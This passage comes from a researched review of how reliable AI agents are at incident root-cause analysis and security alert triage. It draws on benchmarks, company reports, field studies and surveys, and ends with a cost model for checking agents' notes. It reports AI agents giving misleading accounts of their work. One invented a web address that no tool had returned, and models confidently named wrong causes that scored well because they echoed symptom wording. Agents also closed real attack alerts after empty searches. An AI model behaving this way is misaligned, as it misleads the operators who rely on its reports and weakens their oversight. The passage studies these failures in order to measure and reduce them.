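- **Arbitrary choice of evidence:** it picks out some alerts and ignores others without a sensible order of priority.
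- **Failure to update:** it keeps a claim that later evidence has contradicted.

When one of these four mistakes was present, the share of correct answers was at least 15 percentage points lower. That doesn't prove that the mistake caused the wrong answer, because a hard incident could make a model both stall and fail. The list is still useful to people who review notes, but they would have to look for the mistakes in the record of the investigation, because a finished note may show none of them. A model that anchored on a bad deployment in its second step and then ignored the database can write the same paragraph as one that considered both.

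More capable models may still have these problems. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) cites another study from the same year that ran five models on all of OpenRCA and found twelve types of failure. The most common types persisted in the more capable models, and rewording the instructions didn't fix them.

### A wrong cause that scores well

A program can mark the short answers in OpenRCA and ITBench-AA as right or wrong, but investigation notes are written in sentences, which are much harder to mark. Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026) built *CloudIR-Bench* from 950 post-incident reports published by Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and Atlassian. They removed the sentences that gave away the cause, shortened the rest, and asked eight models to write what had gone wrong and how to fix it.

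They scored the answers automatically by comparing them with the engineers' own explanations. Three of their measures count shared words and phrases. The fourth, BERTScore, uses a language model to estimate how similar two texts are in meaning.

On 18 July 2022, Google's customers couldn't attach files to their support requests for five and a half hours. Google reported that the cause was a configuration change in a load balancer, which distributes incoming traffic. The model's answer was that the file-upload function had failed, probably because of a problem in "the backend service, API, or database" behind it. This answer scored highly even though it named the wrong cause.

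Tran and colleagues explain that engineers often describe a cause in the form "A due to B", where A is what customers noticed and B is what broke. The summary already contains A, so the model can repeat it and match phrases in the official answer, such as "file upload" and "users", which raises the score even if B is wrong. An operator already knows A but needs B. In this case, the model's B would have sent them to the upload service when the fault was in the load balancer.

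Tran and colleagues marked 375 of the answers by hand, from three of the better models, to see how often they were right. Only 99 (26.4%) named the correct cause. Seven of those matched the official explanation precisely, and most of the others left out details. GPT-4.1 got 34 out of 125 right, although its average BERTScore was between 80 and 82 out of 100 for each of the five companies' services. The weakest of the eight models averaged 77 to 79. Because BERTScore puts good and bad models within a few points of each other, it is not much use to a team that wants to know whether it can believe a note.

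The 26.4% shouldn't be taken as a measure of how well an agent would perform if it could investigate. These models couldn't search any logs and had only a short description of the symptoms. The file-upload summary, for example, didn't mention a load balancer. An honest engineer in that position would have said the cause was impossible to tell, but the models declined to name a cause in only 16 of the 375 cases and named a wrong one in 260. The official answers may also be incomplete, because companies decide how much to publish about their failures.

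### Missed attacks

Wrong all-clears rarely come to light in practice, so tests are one of the few ways to learn how often agents give them. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) built one such test, ALERT-BENCH, in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*. They replayed four days of recorded activity from a company network, including a multi-stage attack, through ordinary security software and sampled 1,247 of the resulting alerts. Of these, 225 came from the attack and the other 1,022 were harmless.

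For each alert, an agent could search the surrounding records and then had to close the alert or escalate it, meaning pass it to a human analyst. All the agents ran on GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, and they used five methods of reasoning:

- Direct-Prompt makes up to three searches and decides.
- ReAct makes up to five, choosing each one after seeing the last result.
- Self-Consistency runs three ReAct investigations and takes the majority verdict.
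- Self-Refine reviews its own verdict and may change it.
- Chain-of-Verification writes questions to test its verdict, answers them, and may then change it.

Direct-Prompt, the simplest method, did best but still closed 91 of the 225 attack alerts (40.4%). Chain-of-Verification used over six times as much text per alert and missed 70.2%. Most of the attack alerts were possible to judge correctly, since 199 were escalated by at least one method. Tsegai and colleagues reviewed the records of all 6,235 investigations to find out what had happened.

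The agents often treated an empty search as a sign that an alert was harmless. ReAct closed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned nothing, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned something. But an empty result may only mean that the agent searched under the wrong name or in the wrong hour. Overall accuracy can hide this mistake because closing an alert after finding no records is usually correct. Across the five methods, agents that had found no records correctly closed 937 harmless alerts and wrongly closed 211 attack alerts.

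Empty searches can't explain all of these errors. The five methods closed attack alerts 602 times in total, and in 391 of those cases the agent had found some records but still reached the wrong verdict.

Asking the agent to review its own work made things worse. Self-Refine corrected 16 wrong verdicts but made 79 correct ones wrong, and Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 but made 132 wrong. Self-Refine mostly turned correct closures into false alarms, which take up analysts' time. Chain-of-Verification was more dangerous because it reduced the number of attack alerts the agent caught from 121 to 67. In most cases where the agent changed its verdict under Self-Refine, it had found no new records and had only reinterpreted the ones it already had. So a note that the agent has double-checked its conclusion shouldn't reassure anyone unless it also includes what new evidence the agent looked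 at.

The agents also searched about as many times before closing an alert as before escalating one, and four of the five methods had found fewer records before closing. ReAct averaged 0.92 successful searches before it closed an alert and 1.24 before it escalated one. Closing an alert should take more work than escalating it, because an analyst can correct a needless escalation, but perhaps nobody will look at a closed alert again.

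### A separate challenger and judge

Tsegai and colleagues then designed AIDA, a system of three agents, to correct these habits. The Strategist decides what to search for and must give a verdict and the evidence for it. The Adversary sees the verdict and the evidence, but not the Strategist's reasoning, and looks for contradictions and gaps. The Judge decides between them or orders more searching. It may escalate an alert only on concrete evidence of an attack. It may close an alert only on positive evidence that the activity was harmless, or if the search was thorough enough to justify closing it. A plain program runs the searches and records those that found nothing separately from those that failed.

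In one case, the Strategist classified seven logins to the same email account within three minutes as an attack, with 95% confidence. The Adversary objected that every login had succeeded and come from one address inside the company, and that a mail program reconnecting would look the same. The Judge agreed and correctly closed the alert as harmless.

On the same 1,247 alerts, again with GPT-4.1, AIDA missed seven (3.1%) of the 225 attack alerts, which made up 18.0% of the total. It sent 230 alerts (18.4%) to analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the other methods, but only about 12 of the 230 were false alarms. Each alert took about 13 seconds to process and cost about 11 cents.

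The Adversary and Judge contributed less than the design suggests. The Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times, each time correctly stopping a false alarm. It never reversed a decision by the Strategist to close an attack alert. In a smaller test with 54 attack alerts, the Strategist alone and the full system each caught 50, but the extra agents reduced false alarms from five to one.

The fall in missed attacks probably came from better searching. AIDA made 4.8 searches on average before closing an alert and 2.3 before escalating one. One or more of its searches came back empty in only ten of the 225 attack investigations, compared with at least 97 for every other method. Tsegai and colleagues had also adjusted AIDA's instructions using 170 other alerts from the same recording, which may have helped it look in the right places.

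The recording itself is a bigger reason for caution, because nearly all of the attack alerts came from an intruder scanning a website for hidden folders and weaknesses. Two types of alert about web-server errors account for 220 of the 225, and no harmless alert in the sample belongs to either type. A fixed rule that escalated those two types and closed everything else would have missed five attack alerts, two fewer than AIDA, with no false alarms. Nobody could have known that rule beforehand, but its success means that the test provides little evidence about other kinds of attack. AIDA missed all three alerts about scans of other services and one of the two about an intruder gaining extra privileges on a machine.

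Tsegai and colleagues also tried AIDA on a second recording, with a more varied attack and 337 alerts, of which about 20 were real. AIDA caught all but one of the real ones. In the case it missed, the Strategist searched for a web address that occurred only once, found nothing except the original alert, and decided that the alert was harmless. The Adversary and the Judge both agreed because they saw the same incomplete evidence. A reviewer that never runs a search can only catch mistakes that the existing evidence reveals. The researchers didn't run the other five methods on this recording, so it isn't clear how much harder it was.

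AIDA's results also depended heavily on the choice of model. On a sample of 300 alerts, it did as well with Qwen3.5 9B, a small open model, as with GPT-4.1. But it caught fewer than one in ten attack alerts with Llama 3.1 8B, which is similar in size to the Qwen model.

### When the agent trusts its tools

The agents in ALERT-BENCH wrongly took empty searches as a sign that nothing was wrong. An agent can also be misled by another program that reports no problem. *Trusting the Tool* measured the effect of such reports in a related task, in which a language model reads code and decides whether it has a security flaw. The study tested eleven model configurations from four companies on 916 pairs of functions, each pair made up of a flawed version and a repaired one.

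The models got the code along with notes from an analysis program. The researchers had falsified some of the notes, either by reporting a safety check that the code lacked (a false assurance) or by reporting a check as missing when the code contained it (a false alarm). In both cases, the model could have found the error by reading the code.

False assurances reduced the share of real flaws the models detected by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same lines. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy. A model that reads that a check is missing looks for it and finds it, but has no particular reason to look if it reads that the check is present. People make errors of omission for much the same reason.

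Telling the models to treat assurances as unproven claims had no effect on new code, although it seemed to work at first. Checking each note against the code in a separate step and showing the model which ones were false worked better. This raised one model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 percentage points. Another model's gain was about half as large and could have been due to chance.

An agent investigating an incident, unlike one reviewing code, may have nothing like the code itself to check claims against. But it does receive many assurances, such as a passed health check or a scan that finds no threats. If it accepts them as readily as these models did, operators will need to check its all-clears more than its alarms. Outsiders can also influence some of the logs it reads, so even a genuine record can mislead it.

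### Nobody reads the answer in a benchmark

In all of these tests, a program or a researcher marked the answer and nobody acted on it. Two wrong answers can get the same mark but do very different amounts of harm. "The backend service, API, or database" is too vague to mislead an engineer much. Blaming the noisy error counter on a named machine is precise and has a graph to support it, so an engineer could easily spend half an hour on it. A right answer may also fail to help if the operator doesn't believe it or never reads that far.

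Zhao and colleagues rank benchmarks lowest among the kinds of test they grade. Daily use of an agent shows only that people use it. To find out whether it helps, Zhao and colleagues say, researchers have to run a controlled comparison on live systems and measure both how well they recover and what harm is done in the process. AIDA keeps a full record of the evidence, the challenge and the verdict for the analyst, but Tsegai and colleagues haven't yet tested how analysts would use it.

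How analysts react to escalated alerts could change the result completely. In the test, about 95% of the alerts that AIDA escalated were real, so an analyst would have had good reason to take each one seriously. But Tsegai and colleagues note that security teams process tens of thousands of alerts a day, hardly any of which are confirmed break-ins. AIDA escalated about 1.2% of the harmless alerts. At that rate, 10,000 harmless alerts would produce nearly 120 false alarms, perhaps with one real attack among them. That attack would count as caught in the benchmark as soon as AIDA escalated it, even if a tired analyst then closed it along with the false alarms.

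## What teams running these agents report

Teams running these agents can observe whether an engineer believed the agent's note and what happened next, which benchmarks don't measure. But most published figures measure how quickly the agent answered, and several come from companies that sell the agent. Of the five companies discussed here, only Meta reports how often its system finds the right cause, and none reports how often its engineers acted on a wrong one.

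### What slow diagnosis costs

In December 2024, a configuration change at Meta caused routing errors in every region of its network. Engineers rolled the change back, but routing was already too inconsistent for this to restore a clean state. Staff eventually switched equipment in the data centres off and on again, according to Mitra's *Teaching AI to Fight Fires* (2026). Recovery took 28 hours and more than 50 engineers, according to Meta's summary of a talk on the same work (*Teaching AI to Fight Fires*, 2026).

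This is a good argument for using agents, because a correct diagnosis is less useful once a fault has spread. The same rollback might have worked a few minutes earlier. Mitra, who leads reliability work on Meta's recommendation systems, thinks an agent would have connected the change to the failure in under a minute. Nobody can test that now, but a person would probably have taken longer.

Agents also do work that people skip when they are tired. A week before the 2:33 a.m. alarm at Kiro, another alarm looked like a capacity shortage affecting a whole AI model. The agent matched each error to the servers that had handled the request and traced 96.5% of the errors to two isolated groups of servers. This helped uncover a hidden bug in another team's system. Somarouthu says an engineer could have done the same analysis, but not on a weekend night in the middle of an incident.

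Grafana's *A tale of two incident responses* describes an incident that the company's AI assistant and on-call engineers investigated at the same time. The assistant found the cause in eight minutes, 20 minutes before the engineers. This is a fairer comparison than most because both worked on the same fault, but it covers only one incident, and Grafana, which sells monitoring software, published it to promote the assistant.

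### Fast answers at Anthropic and Amazon

Anthropic's on-call agent handles failures in the systems that build and test the company's software. It produces its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident starts, and in the quickest cases it identifies the root cause in four minutes or less. These figures are Anthropic's own, from an article by Sachin Malhotra, the engineer who built the agent. The article also promotes Claude Tag, the product the agent runs on.

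The 14-minute figure measures the time taken to reach an analysis, which may be wrong. Malhotra admits that Claude "doesn't always get it right the first time." He says engineers can step in with their own hypotheses during an investigation, but doesn't say how often they need to.

Claude also decides which alerts can wait until morning. In one example rule, it wakes the engineer if more than 2% of requests fail for over five minutes outside a known deployment period, and otherwise only records the alert in its log. Wrongly leaving an alert until morning is a false all-clear, which the median time to first analysis wouldn't reveal.

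Amazon's Kiro team, which also sells the tool it describes, reports that its agent runs about 250 unattended investigations a month, with a median time of 13.6 minutes. Somarouthu adds that 96.9% of the agent's tool calls only read data. That lowers the risk of the agent breaking something by itself, but people can still cause damage by acting on an agent's wrong conclusions, as the incidents at Meta and Amazon's retail business showed.

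Somarouthu also mentions "hundreds of corrections against thousands of completed runs". This is too vague to give an error rate, since 200 corrections in 9,000 runs would be about 2%, and 900 in 2,000 would be 45%. Some of the corrections had nothing to do with diagnosis, such as telling the agent to stop asking permission before drafting a code change. The count also leaves out wrong notes that nobody noticed.

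The team's most useful finding may be that "confident half-answers cost more than wrong answers". The agent now has to test and rule out competing hypotheses before it states a conclusion, and Somarouthu says this rule helped more than any model upgrade. No figures support this claim, but it fits tests by Riddell and colleagues, in which models that settled on one cause early were more often wrong.

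### Ranked suspects at Meta and Atlassian

Meta (2024) reported "42% accuracy" at finding root causes in its main web code repository, a figure that is easy to misread. The system first used simple rules, such as who owned the affected code, to cut thousands of recent code changes to a few hundred. A language model then looked at up to 20 changes at a time and picked the five most suspicious from each group. It repeated this with the selected changes until only five remained.

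Meta's system counted as successful if the true cause was among its five suggested changes. When its builders tested it on past investigations, it succeeded in 42% of them, and in the other 58% every suggestion was wrong. Even a successful list could include four changes that had not caused the incident. Meta acknowledged that the system could "suggest wrong root causes and mislead engineers" and said it withheld answers with low confidence. Its live suggestions may therefore have been right more often than 42% of the time, but it would have given no answer for some incidents.

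Meta (2025) says that over 300 of its teams now use DrP, a platform that automates investigations, and that it has cut the time to resolve incidents by 20% to 80%. DrP runs 50,000 analyses a day, so if even 1% were misleading, that would be 500 a day.

Mitra's June 2026 figures are for a newer agent that had investigated more than 1,000 incidents. Its first hypothesis is the correct root cause about 40% of the time. The 2024 system had a similar success rate, but the newer agent gets one guess instead of five and considers many kinds of cause besides code changes. The two systems also cover different parts of Meta, so their figures can't be used to measure how much better the newer one is.

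Mitra also reports that when the agent and a senior engineer investigate the same incident separately, their top hypotheses match about 80% of the time. This is hard to reconcile with the agent's first hypothesis being right only 40% of the time. If both figures describe the same hypotheses on the same incidents, the agent and the engineer agreed on a wrong cause at least 40% of the time, and the engineers were right at most 60% of the time. Perhaps the agent improves on its first hypothesis before the comparison, or the two figures come from different incidents. Either way, a team that measures only agreement will miss the mistakes that both make.

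At Meta, the median time from detecting an incident to bringing it under control fell from about 9.5 hours to 3.8. Meta compared two periods, so other improvements may have contributed. The drop is large enough that an engineer could lose 20 minutes to a wrong hypothesis and still finish much sooner than before. But the median doesn't show whether wrong hypotheses made a few incidents much longer.

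Mitra argues that even a wrong first hypothesis gives the engineer a starting point and a body of evidence, which is true if the engineer treats the hypothesis as provisional. The first version of Meta's agent made confident recommendations on incomplete evidence, and engineers soon ignored it. The team later stopped judging the agent only on whether it found the cause, because an answer that arrives in 10 minutes and takes 20 minutes to verify may save no time.

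Atlassian, which sells project-tracking and incident-management software, described a system for its own engineers in a post for CNCF (2026). The system looks for unusual behaviour in measurements, logs and traces, groups what it finds within about five minutes, and follows a map of which programs call which. If the payment program went wrong just before the checkout program that calls it, the system treats payment as the most likely cause. It runs once per incident, and Atlassian is still exploring how a language model could direct it to look further.

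Each hypothesis has a confidence score, which is a weighted sum of two parts:

- **Closeness in time.** Two anomalies separated by a time *t* score exp(−*t*/τ), where τ is a constant that engineers can adjust, and the system averages this over all pairs. With τ set at five minutes, for example, anomalies one minute apart score 0.82 and anomalies ten minutes apart score 0.14.
- **Strength of the path.** This rises with the severity of the anomalies along the route and the strength of the connections between programs, and falls as the time gaps grow.

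Atlassian's sample note names the payment program as the cause, with "Confidence: 0.87". An engineer could easily take that as an 87% chance that the diagnosis is right, but the formula behind it only measures how well the anomalies line up.

Atlassian also records whether engineers accept, reject or refine each hypothesis, and uses their responses to adjust the weights. This should help if engineers reject the wrong hypotheses. But an engineer who believes a wrong hypothesis will accept it, and the system will then learn to produce more like it.

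### How a saved mistake spreads

The agents at Anthropic and Kiro also learn from earlier incidents by saving written lessons, which they read in later investigations. Such lessons can help a great deal, as they did in Huang and colleagues' tests. But unlike a wrong note, which normally affects one incident, a wrong lesson can affect every similar incident that follows.

At Kiro, the program that captured lessons saved whatever text was waiting when a session ended. When a session was interrupted, that text could be raw comments from a ticket, and agents in later sessions treated them as advice from the team. Somarouthu doesn't give the actual comments or say what diagnoses they affected, but a comment such as "probably the database again" might have been one person's passing guess. The team now checks that each entry has the right structure before saving it, and removes bad entries every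 night. The structure check would stop a stray comment but not a false lesson in the correct format.

Kiro's team had a similar problem with its documentation. One outdated line in a reference document ended up in several tickets before a person noticed. The team now asks what misled the agent and corrects that document, so that the mistake doesn't recur in the next session.

At Anthropic, Claude adds the cause and fix of each resolved incident to a file called lessons.md without waiting for approval, and it reads the file at the start of every new investigation. Suppose a full disk slows a build, but Claude blames a network fault, and the build recovers for some other reason. Claude then records the network fault as the cause. The next time a build slows down, Claude checks the network first, finds some minor irregularity, and records the same cause again.

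When a pattern appears often enough, the engineers add it to Claude's permanent investigation instructions. Three entries about network faults would look like three pieces of evidence, even if the second and third came partly from the first. Malhotra doesn't report such a case. An engineer might well catch it, but they would have to go back to the original incident, because the later entries would seem to confirm the first.

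In one lesson in the file, Malhotra made an assumption from a configuration file before looking at the measurements. Claude wrote, "query the data first, then theorize." This is good advice, but an agent that starts by reading about past causes has theories before it queries any data.

Even a true lesson can mislead an agent. In an example from Mitra, an engineer teaches the agent that configuration changes cause more trouble than code releases on a particular service, so it will check configuration changes first next time. This saves time when the pattern holds, but when it doesn't, the agent may find a harmless configuration change made at about the right time and stop looking.

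### What security analysts kept and changed

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) compared notes from an agent called the Companion with what analysts did with them. Two of the researchers worked as analysts in a university's security operations centre during the 14-month study. The team built the Companion there and gave it to experienced colleagues for the last four months. The researchers weren't selling anything, but they were judging their own tool. Six analysts used it on 108 tickets, and three of them handled 100 of those.

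The analysts hardly used the Companion at first, putting only three tickets through it in over four weeks. It reported its lookups as text, and although the text was correct, they wouldn't rely on it. One insisted on repeating every query by hand. The researchers then had the Companion attach screenshots of the pages it had looked up, which a text-only model couldn't have made up, and the analysts put the other 105 tickets through it. One analyst also wanted to see how the Companion had reached its conclusion, which a screenshot of a lookup doesn't show.

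Analysts trusted the Companion's evidence more than its conclusions. They reused at least some of its text on 91% of tickets, but kept its verdict on 67% and its recommendation on 69%. The engineers who tested ARGUS similarly used its diagnoses but questioned its fixes.

When analysts changed the Companion's verdict, they usually rated the alert as less serious. The Companion marked 40 alerts as uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of them as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 involved a service that lets people reach a private computer from the internet. Such a service is usually suspicious, but students at this university often run one. The analysts probably judged these alerts correctly, because they had this information and the Companion did not. In all 26 cases, they also deleted the Companion's statement of uncertainty, so anyone who later reads the closed ticket, including an agent looking for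 lessons, will see only a firm verdict.

In seven cases, the Companion called an alert malicious but the analyst closed it as harmless. Banstola and colleagues consider six of these cases judgment calls and the seventh a clear mistake by the Companion. The alert in the seventh case included a link to a known piece of malware as background reading, and the Companion reported the malware as if it had found it on the computer.

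On another ticket, the Companion listed a suspicious web address that it had made up. The address was in neither the alert nor any search result, and the analyst found out only by asking where it came from. The Companion got its data from a fixed set of tools, but its report could still include something no tool had returned. Mitra says Meta "designed hallucination out" of its agent with the same kind of restriction, because only the tools can supply data. Meta's rule that every conclusion must trace to a query might have caught the made-up address, if something enforced the rule on every detail in the note.

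Banstola and colleagues take the analysts' edits as a sign that they didn't trust the Companion blindly, but the edits show this only for its alarms. The counts in the study imply that analysts accepted all 38 of the Companion's verdicts that an alert was harmless. Those verdicts may all have been right, since most alerts at the centre are harmless. But nobody independently rechecked them, so if the Companion had missed an attack and the analyst had agreed, the study would have counted the verdict as kept.

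The researchers estimate that the three main users saved 30% to 50% of their time, based partly on the analysts' own guesses about how long tickets took by hand. One of the three had estimated eight minutes by hand for a routine ticket and 20 to 30 for a complex one, but took a median of 20.6 minutes per ticket with the Companion, so that analyst's saving is doubtful. Another praised the tool near the end, saying "I don't work tickets without the Companion," which also means that this analyst no longer practised the job without it.

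Banstola and colleagues also cite broader studies of how security staff use language models. In one, 45 analysts asked 3,090 questions over ten months. They mostly wanted help understanding technical data and improving their writing, and they made the decisions themselves. Interviews with 28 professionals at 26 organisations and a separate study of Reddit discussions found that people used the models a good deal but worried about unreliable answers, the work of checking them, data leaks and guidance from their employers.

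### What surveys add, and what nobody counts

The *2026 SANS AI Survey* asked security staff how many times in the past 12 months an AI tool's guidance had led their team in the wrong direction. This comes closer than any of the company figures to counting wrong notes that people followed. Of those surveyed, 32% said never, 23% said one to five times, 20% said six to ten, 13% said 11 to 20, and 9% said more than 20 (Bromiley, 2026, *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights*).

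So about two-thirds had been misled at least once. But the survey relies on memory and doesn't relate the mistakes to how often each team used the tools. A team misled 20 times in 10,000 alerts has a much better tool than one misled three times in 50. Several of those involved also have commercial interests. SANS sells security training, Bromiley works for the security company Prophet Security, and the SANS Institute (2026) lists Google, Microsoft and Datadog among the sponsors of the survey, which had 536 respondents.

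ISC2 (2026), a certification body, surveyed 856 security professionals who use AI at work and reported that 89% had seen AI recommendations lead to incorrect outcomes. This figure is weaker evidence than it sounds because the question was about who is held accountable when this happens. ISC2 counted everyone except those who answered that they had not encountered it yet, so someone who was only describing company policy would have counted as having seen a mistake.

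ISC2 also found that 65% of respondents spent more time than a year earlier deciding when to trust or act on AI recommendations, and 63% spent more time checking AI output. Nearly a quarter said their employer often or very often expected them to act on output without fully understanding how the AI had produced it. Even so, 48% said AI had reduced their stress at work, and 32% said it had increased it.

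Few of the sources measure whether notes were right, and almost none measure what happened when they were wrong:

| Source | Speed | Whether notes were right | Wrong notes that people followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Median of 14 minutes to first analysis | No figure | No figure |
| Kiro | Median of 13.6 minutes | "Hundreds" of corrections | No figure |
| Atlassian | No figure | Engineers' responses recorded but not published | No figure |
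| Meta (2026) | 9.5 hours down to 3.8 | First hypothesis right about 40% of the time | No figure |
| Banstola and colleagues | Estimated saving of 30% to 50% | Analysts kept 67% of verdicts; nobody checked accuracy independently | No figure |
| Bromiley | No figure | No figure | About two-thirds of respondents misled at least once |

None of these teams reports how much time people lost to wrong notes. One reason may be that teams don't collect such figures. In the SANS survey, 45% of respondents tracked time and cost savings, but only 25% tracked the share of real threats their AI caught, and 17% tracked its false alarm rate. An AI tool that closed every alert within seconds would save a lot of time while missing real threats.

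Atlassian already knows which hypotheses its engineers accepted. By comparing them with the cause established after each incident, it could count how often engineers accepted a wrong one. It could also roughly estimate the time lost by measuring how long passed between an engineer accepting a wrong hypothesis and abandoning it.

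## When checking a note is worth the time

Even a team that knows exactly how often its agent is wrong has to decide which notes to check. Checking every note can use up the time the agent saves, but with no checks every error gets through. Under a rule from decision theory, the team compares the time a check takes with the loss it can be expected to prevent. The rule is easy to derive, but operators can badly misjudge the numbers that go into it.

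### The checking rule

Suppose an operator has read a note and is about to act on it. Four quantities matter:

- *p* is the chance that the note is right.
- *v* is the checking cost in minutes.
- *d* is the share of errors that the check would catch.
- *L* is the loss from acting on a wrong note, also in minutes.

An operator who acts at once loses (1 − *p*)*L* on average. One who checks first always spends *v*, and still suffers the loss if the note is wrong and the check misses it, so the average cost is *v* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*L*. Checking is the cheaper option when

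*v* < *d*(1 − *p*)*L*

The right-hand side is the loss the check is expected to prevent. The figures below are illustrative and assume a five-minute check that catches 80% of errors.

| Chance the note is right | Loss if it is wrong | Expected saving | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 60 minutes | 9.6 minutes | Check |
| 95% | 60 minutes | 2.4 minutes | Skip |
| 95%, for a change that is hard to reverse | 600 minutes | 24 minutes | Check |

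The second and third rows could describe the same note. If a mistake would waste an hour, checking is no longer worth the time once the note is about 90% likely to be right. If it would waste ten hours, that threshold rises to about 99%. No single level of confidence makes a note safe to act on, because the threshold depends on the action as well as the note. Rules that require more approval for changes that are harder to reverse follow the same logic.

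For an engineer who only wants to know where to look first, a wrong note might waste ten minutes. If the agent is right 80% of the time, a five-minute check would avoid only 1.6 minutes of wasted work on average, so the engineer should skip the check and go and look. Few agents are right that often. Meta's agent gets the root cause right with its first hypothesis about 40% of the time, and at that rate the check is worth doing whenever a wrong action would waste more than about ten minutes.

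The rule slightly overstates the value of checking because it assumes that catching an error avoids the whole loss. In the model used in *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026), a worker who catches an error still has to redo the task and may get it wrong. A check can also lead an operator to reject a correct note.

Five minutes may also be an underestimate. Salter (2026), in *'My Boss Wants Me to Pick an AI SRE Tool'*, quotes the incident specialist Beth Adele Long, who finds it "a lot more expensive to evaluate AI's wall of text" than to judge a colleague's short claim. *The Checking Problem* (2026), writing about AI in regulated firms, argues that a tool isn't worth using where checking its output takes nearly as much work as making the decision. This can happen in diagnosis too. To confirm that a deployment caused a slowdown, an engineer may have to rule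 out the database, which is much of the investigation the agent was supposed to save.

### How hard to check, and who bears the loss

An operator can also choose how long to check. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats checking as a search in which the chance of having found an error after *V* minutes is 1 − exp(−*V*/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. In Lijo's example, κ is five minutes, a caught error takes ten minutes to repair, and a missed one wastes 600. Checking then saves time on average if the AI is wrong more than about 0.85% of the time.

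Above that level, a worker in the model who checks for the ideal length of time lets errors through in 0.85% of tasks, whether the AI is wrong in 5% of tasks or 30%. A better AI makes fewer errors, but the worker also spends less time checking, so the same share gets through. Making errors quicker to find does reduce the number that get through.

In this model, a worker who believes the AI is wrong a tenth as often as it really is can appear to save about 12 minutes per task, but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the extra errors are counted. A worker who overestimates the error rate tenfold loses only about seven minutes. Lijo tested the idea on an AI reviewer checking briefs that another AI had drafted. When the instructions understated the drafter's error rate tenfold, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, instead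 of none. People may react less sharply than the AI reviewer did to an understated error rate.

A team also needs a lot of evidence to justify not checking. To be 95% confident that an AI's error rate is below 0.85%, it would have to check 352 outputs of the same kind and find no errors. Kiro's agent runs about 250 investigations a month, so its engineers would need roughly six weeks of error-free notes, and probably longer because the incidents are of different kinds.

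The person who decides whether to check often bears only part of the loss. Suppose a wrong change means one hour of extra work for the engineer but loses the company ten hours. If a note is 95% likely to be right, the engineer is better off skipping the check, but the company would want the engineer to do it. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi show that this gap can make a worker less valuable to the employer after AI is introduced, even if the worker reasons perfectly. A small difference in two workers' ability to spot errors can also lead one to check and the other not to check at all. The gap between the decision-maker's loss and the company's may be widest for all-clears, since an analyst who wrongly closes an alert may never hear about it.

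### Rare attacks and false alarms

A security agent can be right far less often when it flags an alert as an attack than when it clears one. Suppose 20 of 1,000 alerts are real attacks, and the agent catches 95% of them but also flags 5% of the harmless alerts. It then flags 19 real attacks and 49 harmless alerts, so only 28% of its flags are correct. Of the 932 alerts it clears, 931 (99.9%) are harmless.

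When real incidents are rare, many flags from an agent that is "95% accurate" can be false. An analyst who hears that figure might still expect nearly every flag to be real, a mistake psychologists call base-rate neglect. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard medical example. If 1% of the women screened have breast cancer, and the test detects 80% of cancers and clears 90% of healthy women, only about 7% of those who test positive have the disease. Even physicians often give a much higher figure.

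A better detection rate would hardly help in the example, since an agent that caught all 20 attacks would still be right in only 20 of 69 flags. If the agent still caught 19 attacks but cut its false alarm rate from 5% to 0.5%, about 19 of 24 flags would be real. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* argued long before AI agents that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for an intrusion detector.

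Tests with equal numbers of real and harmless alerts can make an agent's flags look more reliable than they would be where real alerts are rare. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught all 50 real alerts in one dataset and wrongly flagged four of the 50 harmless ones, so 93% of its flags were right. With the same error rates and 20 real alerts in 1,000, about 20% of its flags would be right. GPT-5 wrongly flagged none of the 50 harmless alerts, but a sample that small can't rule out a false alarm rate of nearly 6%.

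Real attacks can be much rarer than 2%. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues studied 115 million network alerts from a supercomputing centre in Illinois and linked only 0.01% of them to successful attacks. At that rate, about one in 500 of the example agent's flags would be real. This figure makes the agent look a little worse than it is, because one attack can set off many alerts. In a 2021 break-in, the compromised server triggered 1,069 alerts of one type, and an analyst would have needed only one of them to start investigating.

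The agent in the example closes 932 alerts and is wrong about one, so each all-clear is 99.9% likely to be right. Checking each one for five minutes, and catching 80% of errors, would still save time overall if a missed attack created more than about 97 hours of work. That is plausible, since Yang and colleagues found that investigations after an attack lasted 53 days on average. But checking all 932 would take 78 hours, so a team would have to choose the ones where a mistake would do the most damage.

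Human review makes the flags more accurate, but some errors remain. *SIR-Bench* (2026) estimates that experienced analysts catch 85% to 90% of real alerts and correctly dismiss 70% to 80% of harmless ones. An analyst who reviewed the 68 flags at those rates would keep roughly 17 real alerts and 12 harmless ones, and would wrongly dismiss two real ones. This is optimistic because it assumes that the analyst's mistakes are independent of the agent's. A harmless alert that fooled the agent is more likely than most to fool a person too.

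### When agreement adds little

An operator who checks a note by opening its links is mostly testing whether the evidence is real. In the 3:14 a.m. rollback story, the operator would have confirmed that a deployment took place 14 minutes before the alert, but that deployment had nothing to do with the fault. If a team deploys every half hour, about half of its alerts will come within 15 minutes after a deployment, whatever caused the incident.

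The agent chose that evidence from a much larger pool, and an operator who reads only its selection will tend to reach the same conclusion. In Salter's article, Long's colleague John Allspaw asks of AI tools, "what data does it dismiss as unimportant?" Opening the links may catch most invented facts but hardly any overlooked causes. If *d* falls from 0.8 to 0.1, the saving in the first row of the table drops from 9.6 minutes to 1.2, and the check is no longer worth five minutes. The note is still just as risky, so the operator needs a different check or a safer action. Checking evidence that the note left out, such as the list of database sessions in the rollback story, would help more.

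Asking a second AI has a similar weakness. Suppose two agents are each right 80% of the time and choose from one right cause and three equally tempting wrong ones. If their mistakes are independent, an answer they agree on is 98% likely to be right. If the second always repeats the first one's mistakes, their shared answer is only 80% likely to be right, the same as one agent's answer alone.

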